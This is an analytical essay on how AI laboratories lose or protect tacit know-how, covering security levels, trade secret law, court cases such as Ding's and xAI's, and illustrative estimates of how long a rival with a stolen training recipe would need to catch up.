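Estimating a learning curve requires data on the cost of making much the same thing many times. Benkard had data on 250 aircraft, and most of the work stayed the same even when a new model was introduced. A leading AI laboratory makes only a few large models, and each usually differs from the last in size, data and design.

If a laboratory halves the cost of training a model to a given standard in a year, it may have learned from practice. It may also have bought better chips or read about a better method in someone else's paper. Better methods have quickly reduced the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, and laboratories with no experience of their own could use many of these methods. Published reports rarely include the staff hours or failed attempts that would help separate these causes.

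A laboratory could collect better data itself. It could train the same small reference model every few months, with the same chips and software, and give the job to a different group of engineers each time. If it recorded their hours and mistakes, it could see whether groups with recent practice did better than those without. This would measure forgetting separately from progress in chips and methods, though it would reveal little about the largest training runs.

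### When the method changes

Lockheed rarely changed its production process once work was under way. Executives in the industry told Benkard that even changes meant to improve efficiency could set workers back by upsetting their routines. AI laboratories can't protect their experience by keeping their methods fixed, because they would soon fall behind.

Suppose each new design preserves 70 percent of the experience that engineers gained on the previous one, as in Benkard's estimate for the L-1011. After three design changes, only 34 percent of the original experience is still useful, even if nobody has left or forgotten anything. Nobody has measured this share for AI, and it must vary between skills. Knowing how to investigate a noisy loss should last longer than knowing how to split one type of model across GPUs, which engineers had to partly relearn for mixture-of-experts models.

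Old experience can also mislead when a team remembers it accurately but the lesson no longer applies. The Marin team, for example, left out QK-Norm because earlier runs had been stable without it.

Good records, regular practice and low turnover slow forgetting, but they can't make an outdated method useful again. Obsolescence also affects a thief, who may spend a year mastering a stolen method that the laboratory has since dropped. But the laboratory's own staff have to learn the replacement too, and they lose part of the lead they gained from practice each time the method changes.

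## What can document controls, contracts and compartments protect?

A laboratory that keeps replacing its methods loses less when somebody steals an old one, but it still has to protect the methods it uses now. Staff may record a single method in code and in a memo, and also discuss it over lunch. The method may also depend partly on one developer's memory of a failed run. Encryption protects the memo if someone loses a laptop, but it doesn't protect what people say to each other. A contract can forbid the developer to tell a rival about the failed run, but the laboratory may never find out whether she complies.

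### Documents, code, conversation and memory

Documents are the easiest to control. A company can label each one by sensitivity, store it where only named people can open it, and log who does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend these measures, and for the most sensitive material they add hidden marks unique to each reader, so that the company can trace a leaked copy. They also suggest "canary traps", in which the company circulates slightly different versions of a training recipe and watches for one to turn up outside. A trap can reveal a leak only after it has happened, and the altered recipes could also teach the company's own new staff wrong settings.

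Code is harder to restrict because people need it for their work. A company can have software assemble the sensitive parts of a program only when a job runs, and remove access afterwards. A researcher can then use a component without holding a copy of it, but if she can't read it, she can't repair it or learn from it. An AI coding assistant that can search all the company's code may also reveal part of it to someone who doesn't have permission to open the original, so the assistant needs the same restrictions as the person using it.

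To prevent leaks in conversation, companies rely mostly on training and on telling fewer people. The experts the RAND team consulted worried more about people, including staff who let something slip in a casual chat or conference talk, than about computers. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details their employer considers secret.

No technical control can take back an insight once somebody has learned it. The RAND researchers add that former employees might not recognise that what they know is proprietary. An engineer who thinks that everyone shuffles data as her old team did will describe the method to new colleagues without meaning to break any promise. Her manager could go through her projects with her before she leaves and tell her what to keep confidential, but would mention the method only if he or she had noticed that it was unusual.

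### What the security levels ask of researchers

The RAND framework lists 44 ways an insight could leak. The RAND team took 38 from its earlier work on protecting model weights and added six, most of which involve what people know, say or leave in view. Experts rated how feasible each route was for attackers of different strengths. They thought even the weakest attackers could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

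Each of the five security levels includes all the measures of the level below it and should stop a stronger class of attacker. Level 1 adds little to ordinary good practice. For each higher level, the table gives the rough size of the operation it is meant to withstand and some of the ways it would change a researcher's work.

| Level | Attacker | New demands on researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One capable hacker with several weeks and $10,000 | Attend security training, use only approved browser extensions, share sensitive results only with teams that need them |
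| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Use no personal devices for research, clear desks, accept spot checks and monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's support | Leave phones outside secure areas, get approval for travel and publications, report relationships that could expose them to pressure |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years, $1 billion and a state's support | Pass government-style vetting, do no sensitive work remotely, accept tighter travel limits and perhaps live on site |

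Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most companies could reach level 2 cheaply, and compare level 3 to what defence contractors already do. Levels 4 and 5 could take years to prepare and might need a government's help. They claim only that level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

The experts disagreed most about measures that would make research slower or less collaborative. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security was a heavy burden, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified that burden in a particular organisation. They also disagreed about physical measures such as soundproof rooms. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth having, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential for protection against states.

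The dispute over strict security is hard to settle because the answer depends on how much it slows research and how much it reduces the chance of theft, and nobody has published good estimates of either. Suppose a laboratory is six months ahead of its rivals, and strict security would slow its research by 10 percent, or 1.2 months of progress a year. If strict security also cuts the yearly chance of losing the whole lead to theft from 30 percent to 10 percent, it saves an expected 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months a year, which equals the progress lost. If it slows research by 15 percent instead, the laboratory loses 1.8 months a year to save the same 1.2.

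The panel was also better equipped to judge attacks than to judge how security rules hinder research. Of the 20 participants, four had expertise in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. Researchers who had worked under such rules might have described their effects differently.

### What an employee may take with her

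Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains that American federal law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because it is not generally known or easy to find out, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Access controls are therefore useful legally as well as practically, since a company that let everybody read its training recipe may have trouble claiming in court that the recipe was secret.

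An employee may take her general skill and knowledge to a new job, even if her old employer paid for her to acquire them. She may not take the employer's particular secrets, and in most American courts this is true even if she carries them only in her head. In 1999, Washington's supreme court held that an insurance agent had no more right to use client information from memory than from a written list he had taken.

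The boundary between professional skill and trade secrets is clear at the extremes. A researcher who has learned to distrust gains that appear only in the smallest training runs has become better at her profession. If she remembers that a certain optimizer lost its advantage above 10 billion parameters in her old laboratory's tests, that result is probably a trade secret. The case is harder if she has forgotten the figures and just has a hunch that the optimizer won't work in large models. Her hunch comes from secret experiments, but neither she nor a judge can easily separate it from the rest of her experience.

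Knowledge of what failed raises the same difficulty. According to the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which most American states have adopted, results showing that a process will not work can be a trade secret. This could matter a lot in AI, where a list of failed experiments may represent months of computing. But a recruit can hardly be expected to suggest an idea she knows will fail, and if she stays silent while her new colleagues choose a different one, nobody outside the room will know whether she influenced them.

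Trade secret law also allows a competitor to buy a product and work out how it was made. An insight that shows in a model's behaviour, such as the idea of reasoning at length before answering, therefore gets little protection once the model is on sale. The law is less settled on distillation, where a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. Beck Reed Riden cites a 2020 decision about a program that collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The court held that collecting quotes on that scale could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote.

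### Contracts that stop people from competing

In California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, a company generally can't avoid these questions by barring its researchers from joining competitors. The state has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872, with an exception for people who sell a business. Since 2024, its law has treated such agreements as void wherever the employee signed them.

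California enforces ordinary confidentiality agreements, which bar employees from disclosing secrets but let them work elsewhere. But a company can't avoid the state's ban on non-competes by defining "confidential" too broadly. In 2020 a state appeal court refused to enforce an agreement so broad that it would in effect have barred a former employee from securities trading permanently.

Some other states accept an argument called inevitable disclosure, in which a company claims that its former employee can't do her new job without relying on its secrets, even if she has taken nothing and means to keep her word. In the best-known case, from 1995, a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager from taking up his duties at Quaker Oats for several months. He knew PepsiCo's plans for competing with Quaker's drinks, and the court compared him to a player who joins the opposing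 team with the playbook before the big game.

The argument fits tacit knowledge well, since a researcher can't decide to stop using her judgement. For the same reason, it could keep any experienced researcher from changing jobs. A California appeal court rejected it in 2002 because it would impose a non-compete that the employee never agreed to. The 2016 federal trade secret statute lets a court set conditions on an employee's new job only if there is evidence that she may misuse secrets, and not merely because of what she knows.

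A delay would still help a former employer whose secrets go out of date quickly. If a method stays useful for a year, keeping a researcher who knows it away from competitors for six months removes half of its value to them. A company in California can get such a delay by paying a researcher to stay, but she can refuse.

### Linwei Ding's files

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to trial evidence reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026), he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, the networking hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors said he downloaded the files to his own computer less than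 two weeks before he resigned in December 2023.

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August, ruling that prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended at the time that the Chinese government would benefit (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison for the thefts. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine (Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*).

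Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that in October the American government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding.

The copied files gave prosecutors dates, page counts and an account in Ding's name. He had also founded a company in China, Zhisuan, which claimed in one document to have experience with Google's platform and wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors did not have to prove this claim to convict him, so the case doesn't show how much the files would have helped Zhisuan. If Ding had left without any files, he could have made much the same promise to investors based on his experience of Google's systems, but prosecutors would have had a far weaker case.

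### xAI's suits over departing staff

In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, for allegedly taking trade secrets. A month later it sued OpenAI, claiming that eight former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot, when they left to join OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI file a revised complaint. She wrote that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the thefts or that the employees used any stolen secrets in their new jobs (Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*).

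The revised complaint focused on Li, who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June the judge dismissed it too, this time permanently. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets. According to Asan's Turkish news report, *ABD'de, xAI'ın "ticari sırlarını çaldığı" iddiasıyla OpenAI'a açtığı dava düşürüldü* (2026), she also faulted xAI for treating a recruiter's questions about past experience as a request for trade secrets.

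The court did not decide whether any of the employees took files. Its ruling shows that a company cannot win against a former employee's new employer just because the employee copied a file and changed jobs. Every interviewer has to ask what a candidate has worked on, and an honest answer may pass on some know-how without breaking any law.

In these disputes, know-how mostly leaves a company through copying, but that may be because copying leaves evidence. A researcher who takes nothing and explains a method at a whiteboard is unlikely to end up in court. Lawyers' advice also concentrates on copied material. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk tell companies to recover devices, check access logs and have departing employees swear that they have kept nothing. They also advise companies that hire from competitors to get a written assurance that the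 recruit has brought no confidential information. A recruit can easily give that assurance about files, but can't honestly extend it to the judgement they developed in their previous job.

### Should a laboratory write its know-how down?

Leaving know-how unwritten keeps it from a thief who copies the server, but the organization risks losing it, as happened with Fogbank, whose makers kept few records. Newcomers also take longer to train if they have to learn everything from a colleague who has time to explain. The know-how can still leave with the people who have it, and in California a competitor can usually bring this about by offering them jobs.

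Unwritten know-how is also hard to defend in court. A company suing over a trade secret in California must identify the secret with reasonable precision before it can demand the other side's documents. If nobody wrote the method down, the company has to reconstruct what its former employee knew and persuade a judge that it was more than her general skill. A dated memo in a restricted folder helps with both tasks.

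A thief can copy a memo in a second, and it may explain the part he would have found hardest. The harm depends on how much the memo adds to whatever else he could take. A comment explaining why a data filter has a limit of 30 percent adds little for a thief who has the code and can test other limits on small models. A catalogue of every large experiment that failed adds far more, because he would have to repeat the experiments to reproduce it. The laboratory's own researchers also need the catalogue, to avoid repeating those experiments. It would make sense to explain routine code freely but keep the catalogue in a separate store, which researchers consult when they plan a large run.

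AI agents make this separation harder to maintain because they are more useful if they can search all such records. At level 4, the RAND framework bans outside coding assistants from sensitive work, so a company would have to run its own. Even at level 2, the framework warns against training a model on sensitive insights if outsiders will be able to query it.

### What compartments do to learning

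A compartment is a part of the secret information that only a listed group of people may see. At level 2, managers share sensitive results only with the teams that need them. At level 3, each compartment has a code name, a list of members and its own confidentiality agreement. At level 4, each compartment also has its own encryption keys, so that no insider can obtain a complete set of insights. At level 5, people in the most sensitive compartments belong to only one and rarely move to another.

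Suppose 40 people develop a model and all of them know the whole recipe. A competitor that hires any one of them could learn all of it. If the company divides the recipe among five compartments of eight people, the competitor needs at least five recruits. But the number of pairs of colleagues who can discuss the details of their work falls from

40 × 39 / 2 = 780

to 5 × (8 × 7 / 2) = 140. A newcomer has seven experienced colleagues to learn from instead of 39, and if a few people leave one compartment, nobody else in the company can fully replace them.

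The American and British atomic bomb programmes illustrate the choice. Los Alamos let its scientists discuss one another's work at a regular colloquium, although the general in charge of the Manhattan Project preferred strict compartments. One of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, could describe the whole bomb to Soviet intelligence. Secrecy divided the British project more, and its parts needed slow, expensive improvement. Neither outcome had a single cause, and Los Alamos also had far more money and people.

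Faults in AI training often cross the boundaries a company would naturally draw between compartments. Hugging Face's engineers, for example, could trace a noisy loss to the order of the training documents only because the people watching the loss could also see the data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that keeping people in one compartment is particularly hard in AI, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas.

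Some security measures may help spread skill. Level 4 requires people with high privileges to take holidays and rotate duties, so that a substitute might notice any misuse. The substitute also has to learn the job, and the company finds out whether anyone else can do it. A second person could then take the knowledge to a competitor, but could also teach it to colleagues.

Compartments work best for a compact insight that few people need. On a team of 40, three engineers can write the routine that uses a new attention method, and the other 37 can run it without knowing how it works. But people learn to judge whether a large training run is healthy by seeing many runs and hearing colleagues from other teams explain what went wrong. A company that divides up this experience makes it harder for one person to leave with the skill, but also makes the skill harder for anyone to learn.

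## How long would a rival with the written recipe still be delayed?

Despite strict controls, a rival may obtain a laboratory's whole written recipe, including the code, settings and memos, but it would still have to train a model with it. People who have worked in or close to the leading laboratories disagree about how much such a theft would be worth, partly because they are measuring different things.

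### What the secrets are worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that stealing American laboratories' algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He estimated that better algorithms make computing power about three times more effective each year, so a tenfold advantage equals about two years of progress. He feared that leaks could leave the United States with a lead of one or two months instead of one or two years.

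Aschenbrenner thought someone could pass on many of the key secrets in a short conversation. Staff at trading firms had told him that an hour's talk with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage. But he also thought labs could defend their secrets, because probably only dozens of people at each one need to know how to implement a given breakthrough. If so, a rival who hears only the idea still has to work out how to implement it.

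Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that AI companies have "that much secret sauce". In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* he points out that models with public weights are not far behind the best closed ones, although their developers have less computing power and worse data. He guesses that working inside a leading company would help him as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. That figure measures information useful for making AI safe, and he thinks most technical secrets have little bearing on that, so it is not an estimate of how long a rival would need to copy a model.

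Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made two statements that seem to conflict. In March 2025 he said that many algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (Council on Foreign Relations, transcript of *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). That August, on the podcast Cheeky Pint, he said that others tend to discover simple ideas independently soon afterward. He thought the know-how for building complicated systems was much easier to defend, because many people hold it collectively.

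Both statements can be true, since a few lines of code may be worth a lot of money for the short time that nobody else has them. Each also suited his purpose at the time. In March he was asking for government help against espionage, and in August he was explaining how Anthropic could keep a commercial lead. Shlegeris offers some independent support for the second statement, saying that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them.

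The RAND researchers put more weight on who receives the secret, because a recipe is of little use without chips, data and skilled engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a less capable thief could still sell the recipe to a more capable one, or use part of it to fix a particular weakness. A capable thief who had stolen the technique of training on human feedback before it was published could have used it to improve every later model.

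### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows where these views differ. Its numbers are invented for illustration and do not describe any real laboratory. Suppose the original team spent S months searching for a good method and E months on execution, meaning preparing the data and machines, training the model and testing it. The written recipe removes a share r of the search, but the rival loses T months because of tacit knowledge that the recipe leaves out. The rival then needs

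(1 − r)S + E + T

months. If the original took 24 months, with 14 of search and 10 of execution, and the recipe removes 80 percent of the search, the rival still has 2.8 months of searching to do. With a tacit term of 4 months, it needs 2.8 + 10 + 4 = 16.8 months and saves 7.2 compared with the original team.

Most of the 16.8 months does not come from missing tacit knowledge, since a rival who understood everything perfectly would still need 12.8 months. The theft would save no time if the delay from missing tacit knowledge reached 11.2 months, the search time that the recipe removes.

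The tacit term should be small for a compact idea, such as a change to the attention calculation, and large for a complete training system. It should also be smaller for a team that has trained similar models before. The table changes only this term.

| What the rival copies | Rival's skill | Tacit term (months) | Time to copy (months) | Saved against the original 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact idea | Skilled | 0.5 | 13.3 | 10.7 |
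| Compact idea | Unskilled | 2 | 14.8 | 9.2 |
| Large training system | Skilled | 4 | 16.8 | 7.2 |
| Large training system | Unskilled | 12 | 24.8 | −0.8 |

In the last row, the unskilled rival takes slightly longer to copy the system than the original team took to invent it. The theft can still save the rival time, because it would probably have needed more than 24 months on its own. If it would have needed 36, the recipe saves it 11.2 months, more than it saves the skilled rival. A laboratory that wants to stay ahead of its closest competitor should worry most about skilled thieves, but a government trying to stop a technology from spreading may worry more about how much unskilled thieves gain.

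Access to chips can affect the delay more than skill or secrecy does. Suppose the main training run takes 3 of the 10 months of execution. A rival with a third as many chips would need 9 months for that run, adding 6 months to the total. That is longer than the delay a skilled rival would face from missing tacit knowledge when building the large system. The need for plutonium raises the same difficulty in the case of the Soviet copy of the atomic bomb.

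Adding the terms is also a simplification, because engineers can learn part of what they lack while they wait for chips or prepare data. If 2 of the 4 months of learning overlap with execution, the rival finishes in 14.8 months instead of 16.8.

The four positions mostly concern different terms. Aschenbrenner believes the search is long and a stolen recipe removes most of it. Shlegeris doubts that rivals have much left to steal. If rivals already know half of what the search found, the recipe saves them at most 5.6 months of searching instead of 11.2, and a tacit term of 4 months cancels most of that. Amodei's argument about engineering implies a large tacit term for complex systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that both execution and the tacit term depend on the rival.

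### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

Nobody has published a record of how long a rival took to use a complete stolen AI recipe. The nearest evidence comes from rivals who caught up without the recipe. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 but did not publish the training method. DeepSeek's paper on R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests, is dated 22 January 2025, about four months later.

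This is much faster than even the easiest case in the table, but DeepSeek had already built the base model, V3, so it needed only the later stages of training in those four months. It may also have started work on reasoning before September. OpenAI's product then showed that the approach worked, which would have justified putting more people and chips on it.

The lag is longer if we count from OpenAI's own discovery. Shlegeris notes that OpenAI's reasoning project, then known as Q*, existed by November 2023 at the latest, about 14 months before R1. OpenAI therefore kept it secret for about ten months before the release. He has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies knew about the method. Secrecy may therefore have protected the idea quite well until OpenAI started selling a product based on it.

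R1 also complicates Amodei's claim that engineering know-how is defensible. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. If he is right, DeepSeek had developed much of this know-how itself. Know-how that is hard to steal can still give a laboratory little protection against a competitor that can develop its own.

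The R1 report left out details, and Yu's team took about two months to make up for them in *DAPO*. This suggests that tacit knowledge would delay a skilled team working on a fairly compact method by weeks or a few months, though some of the missing details may have been deliberately withheld rather than tacit.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

A broader comparison uses open-weight models, which anyone can download. In October 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a single score. In May 2026, it reported that open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January, which it described as a slight widening of the gap.

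The lag is the time since closed models first reached the same score. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had come out five months earlier with a score of 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. These scores are uncertain (Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159), so the lag of any single model is much less reliable than the average.

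The lag also depends on the skill being tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Public tests may also understate the lag, by almost a factor of two according to *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compared public and private tests. Correcting for this would raise Epoch's latest average from four months to nearly eight. But the post notes that private testers often run open models through outside providers, whose poorer service may exaggerate the lag.

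Another problem, according to the newsletter Interconnects, is that standard tests give models only simple tools. Developers train their models to work inside more elaborate coding programs such as Claude Code, so scores from these tests may not show how the models compare in ordinary use.

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that a few American laboratories would move far ahead of open models unless their secrets leaked. They have not moved far ahead on Epoch's index. Aschenbrenner could reply that the secrets did leak, and Shlegeris that there were few secrets to begin with. Both explanations fit the size of the gap, so we can't use it to decide between them.

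### Why a short lag doesn't prove that copying is quick

A model that lags another by four months may have taken much longer than four months to make. If two laboratories with no contact each need 24 months to develop a model, and one starts four months after the other, it also finishes four months later. An observer who sees only the release dates might wrongly conclude that the second laboratory copied the first one's work in four months. A four-month lag is therefore compatible with the 16.8 months in the illustrative model, or with a much longer time.

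Several other causes affect the lag. Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, discussed them in her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. The hearing concerned Chinese theft of American technology, and much of her testimony was about distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this by using more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its models.

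Toner thinks distillation helps Chinese companies but is unlikely to be the main reason they follow American companies so quickly. It supplies training data and lets a developer shorten or skip some stages, but it can't reproduce a whole model. The other factors she names include real innovation by Chinese researchers, people who change employers with secrets in their heads, and theft by hackers or insiders. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how it develops its technology. Toner says public information doesn't show how much distillation contributes.

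Distillation makes the lag a poor measure of know-how, because a student model can learn to give good answers without its developers learning how the teacher's developers got them. Shlegeris therefore warns that the gap in capability understates how far behind open developers are in algorithms. Staff moves also shorten the lag, but they do so because a recruit may bring the tacit knowledge the rival lacks.

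A shortage of chips can lengthen the delay, because a developer may understand a method perfectly and still need more time to use it. Amodei said that DeepSeek had relatively little computing power, some of it from smuggled chips.

Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, shows how hard these causes are to separate. Released in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5, it scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained it with about an eleventh of the computing power used for GPT-5. Amodei says the cost of reaching a given level of intelligence falls about fourfold a year, so six months of ordinary progress would explain only a factor of two. Moonshot might have found much better methods or relied heavily on distillation. Epoch's figure for GPT-5, which Epoch labels speculative, might also be wrong.

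Release dates also distort estimates of the lag. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Shlegeris, so anyone who measured a competitor's lag from the release would have missed those months. He thinks competition has since forced companies to release models much sooner. The lag measured from release dates could therefore change because companies changed how long they wait to release, even if competitors take just as long to catch up.

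Some of these causes lengthen the gap and others shorten it, and nobody has measured them separately, so we can't subtract them from Epoch's four months to find the part due to tacit knowledge. I think the open-weight evidence counts against the strong claim that secrecy and unwritten skill together keep capable rivals years behind. But we can infer little from it about how a rival would fare if it started with a stolen recipe and no comparable experience.

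### The same delay in a faster race

The cost of a delay depends on how much the leader improves in the meantime. If better algorithms make computing power g times more effective each year, a rival that is d months behind in algorithms has a disadvantage of

g^(d/12).

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put g, the annual gain, at about 3 times. The table compares this with progress twice and three times as fast, or annual gains of 9 and 27 times.

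| Gain from algorithms per year | Disadvantage after 4 months | Disadvantage after 16.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 4.7 times |
| 9 times | 2.1 times | 22 times |
| 27 times | 3 times | 101 times |

At today's rate of progress, a rival could make up for a four-month delay by using about 44 percent more computing power. If progress were three times as fast, the rival would have to triple its computing power. Shlegeris similarly says of his own estimate that two months of inside information would be worth far more if AI systems were rapidly speeding up AI research.

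Faster research could also make stolen recipes less useful. Suppose that, in the illustrative model, search and execution both take half as long, but people still need 4 months to acquire the missing tacit knowledge. The original team then finishes in 12 months. The rival needs 1.4 + 5 + 4 = 10.4 months, so the recipe saves it only 1.6 months instead of 7.2. If AI agents also helped the rival's engineers learn twice as fast, acquiring the tacit knowledge would take 2 months and the saving would rise to 3.6.

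A company with a clear lead might also stop releasing its best models and use them only for its own research, which Shlegeris expects could happen. Rivals could then no longer distil those models or learn from seeing what they can do, so the public lag could grow even if the company protected its written secrets no better than before.

Stolen weights could instead shorten the delay. Aschenbrenner most fears that a rival will steal a model that can do AI research by itself. The thief could put many copies to work at once, even if its own researchers had been far behind. The four-month term for tacit knowledge is based on people having to acquire the missing skill. It could shrink sharply if the stolen model already had that skill and the thief had enough chips to run it.
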